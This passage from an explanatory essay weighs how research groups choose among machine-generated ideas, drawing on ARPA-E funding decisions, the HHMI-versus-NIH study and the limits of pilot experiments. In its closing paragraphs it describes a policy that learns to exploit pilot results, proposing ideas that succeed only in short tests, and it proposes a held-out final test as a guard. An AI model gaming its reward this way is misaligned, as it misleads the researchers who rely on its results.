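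The similar results don't show that disagreement is a sign of quality. Directors were technical experts who read the proposals and the applicants' replies, so they may have recognized which low-scoring projects were good. Automatically picking the most disputed machine-written ideas would leave out that judgment. Goldstein and Kearney also had no outcome data for rejected proposals, so they couldn't compare the low-scoring projects that directors funded with the higher-scoring ones those projects displaced.

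Once a project is funded, ARPA-E staff also change its milestones, budget and timeline when necessary, according to the National Academies. This is closer to the two-stage procedure than a single yes-or-no decision would be, but the comparison of project outcomes does not measure how much these changes helped.

### Grants that tolerate early failure

Researchers should not always abandon an idea after a bad first result. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists who had grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction, while NIH grants have shorter review cycles and goals set in advance.

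Azoulay and colleagues weighted the two groups to make them comparable and examined how each scientist's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI support increased the number of publications by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. For a funder that cares mainly about the best results, the additional successes are worth the additional flops.

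The study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure, because HHMI support also brings more freedom and a longer horizon. Its scientists had excellent records and could respond to a failed experiment by asking a better question. A machine-written proposal improves after a failure only if the system or a person revises it. The study is still a reason to be careful with step 3, where one poor pilot can permanently lower an idea's bounds. Many of DeepScientist's failed tests had ended early because of implementation errors, so a group should at least check that a pilot worked as intended before counting the result against the idea.

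### Where pilots can mislead

Some ideas work only at full scale. Suppose C's advantage appears only in a large experiment, and its pilot gives 4. With an e of 1, its new bounds are 3 and 5, which exclude its true value of 7.5, and the group confidently commits to A. The group could allow for the change of scale by setting e to 4 for ideas of this type, but the pilot's range would then be 0 to 8, which contains C's entire old range, so the group would learn nothing. Running pilots at two or three sizes can help if the results show a trend. If the benefit appears suddenly at a size too large for the group to test, pilots won't show it, and the group has to decide whether to take the risk without that evidence.

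Slow fields have a similar problem. If a pilot takes three years and the group has to commit in one, the result can improve only later decisions. The group can run several pilots in parallel, varied enough that they don't all fail for the same reason, or it can use an early measurement that predicts the final result. It could also train a model on past experiments to stand in for the real ones, which the tutorial on Bayesian optimization recommends when experiments are costly. But without new experiments, that model is another fixed reward model.

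The procedure also depends on the widths, and reviewers' disagreement is a poor substitute for them. Reviewers may disagree because they have different priorities, even when the outcome is predictable. They may also agree about an unfamiliar idea because they share a prejudice, as the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues suggests. Disagreement can still be a good reason to run a pilot, as long as the group doesn't treat it as a confidence bound.

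A model's estimates of its own uncertainty also have limits. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) paired a language model that proposes designs with a statistical model that predicts their performance and estimates its own uncertainty, and they updated the statistical model after every experiment. After 200 tests on an antibody-design task, mean binding energy was 18.2% lower (lower is better) than when the language model worked from its own reflections. This is good evidence for learning from experiments, although it doesn't separate the effect of the uncertainty estimates from that of better predictions. They caution that neither the predictions nor the uncertainty estimates are meaningful for designs that the statistical model can't represent. The same would apply to some unconventional research ideas. A research group can check its own uncertainty ranges by recording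 them before each pilot and counting how often the results fall inside them, separately for familiar and unfamiliar ideas.

Finally, the policy can learn to exploit pilot results too. If it trains on them, it may propose ideas that do well only in short experiments, such as a change that speeds up the first half hour of training and then stops helping. Even if the policy doesn't train on them, picking the best of many pilots brings back the optimizer's curse, so the winning result will tend to be higher than the idea's true value.

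Repeating the winner's pilot and judging it by the second result alone removes this inflation, but it doesn't reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in either pilot. The last test before commitment should therefore differ from the earlier ones, perhaps by running longer or using different data, and the policy should never receive the result of this last test as a reward. The group would have to set aside money for it in step 1, which leaves less for finding ideas like C.
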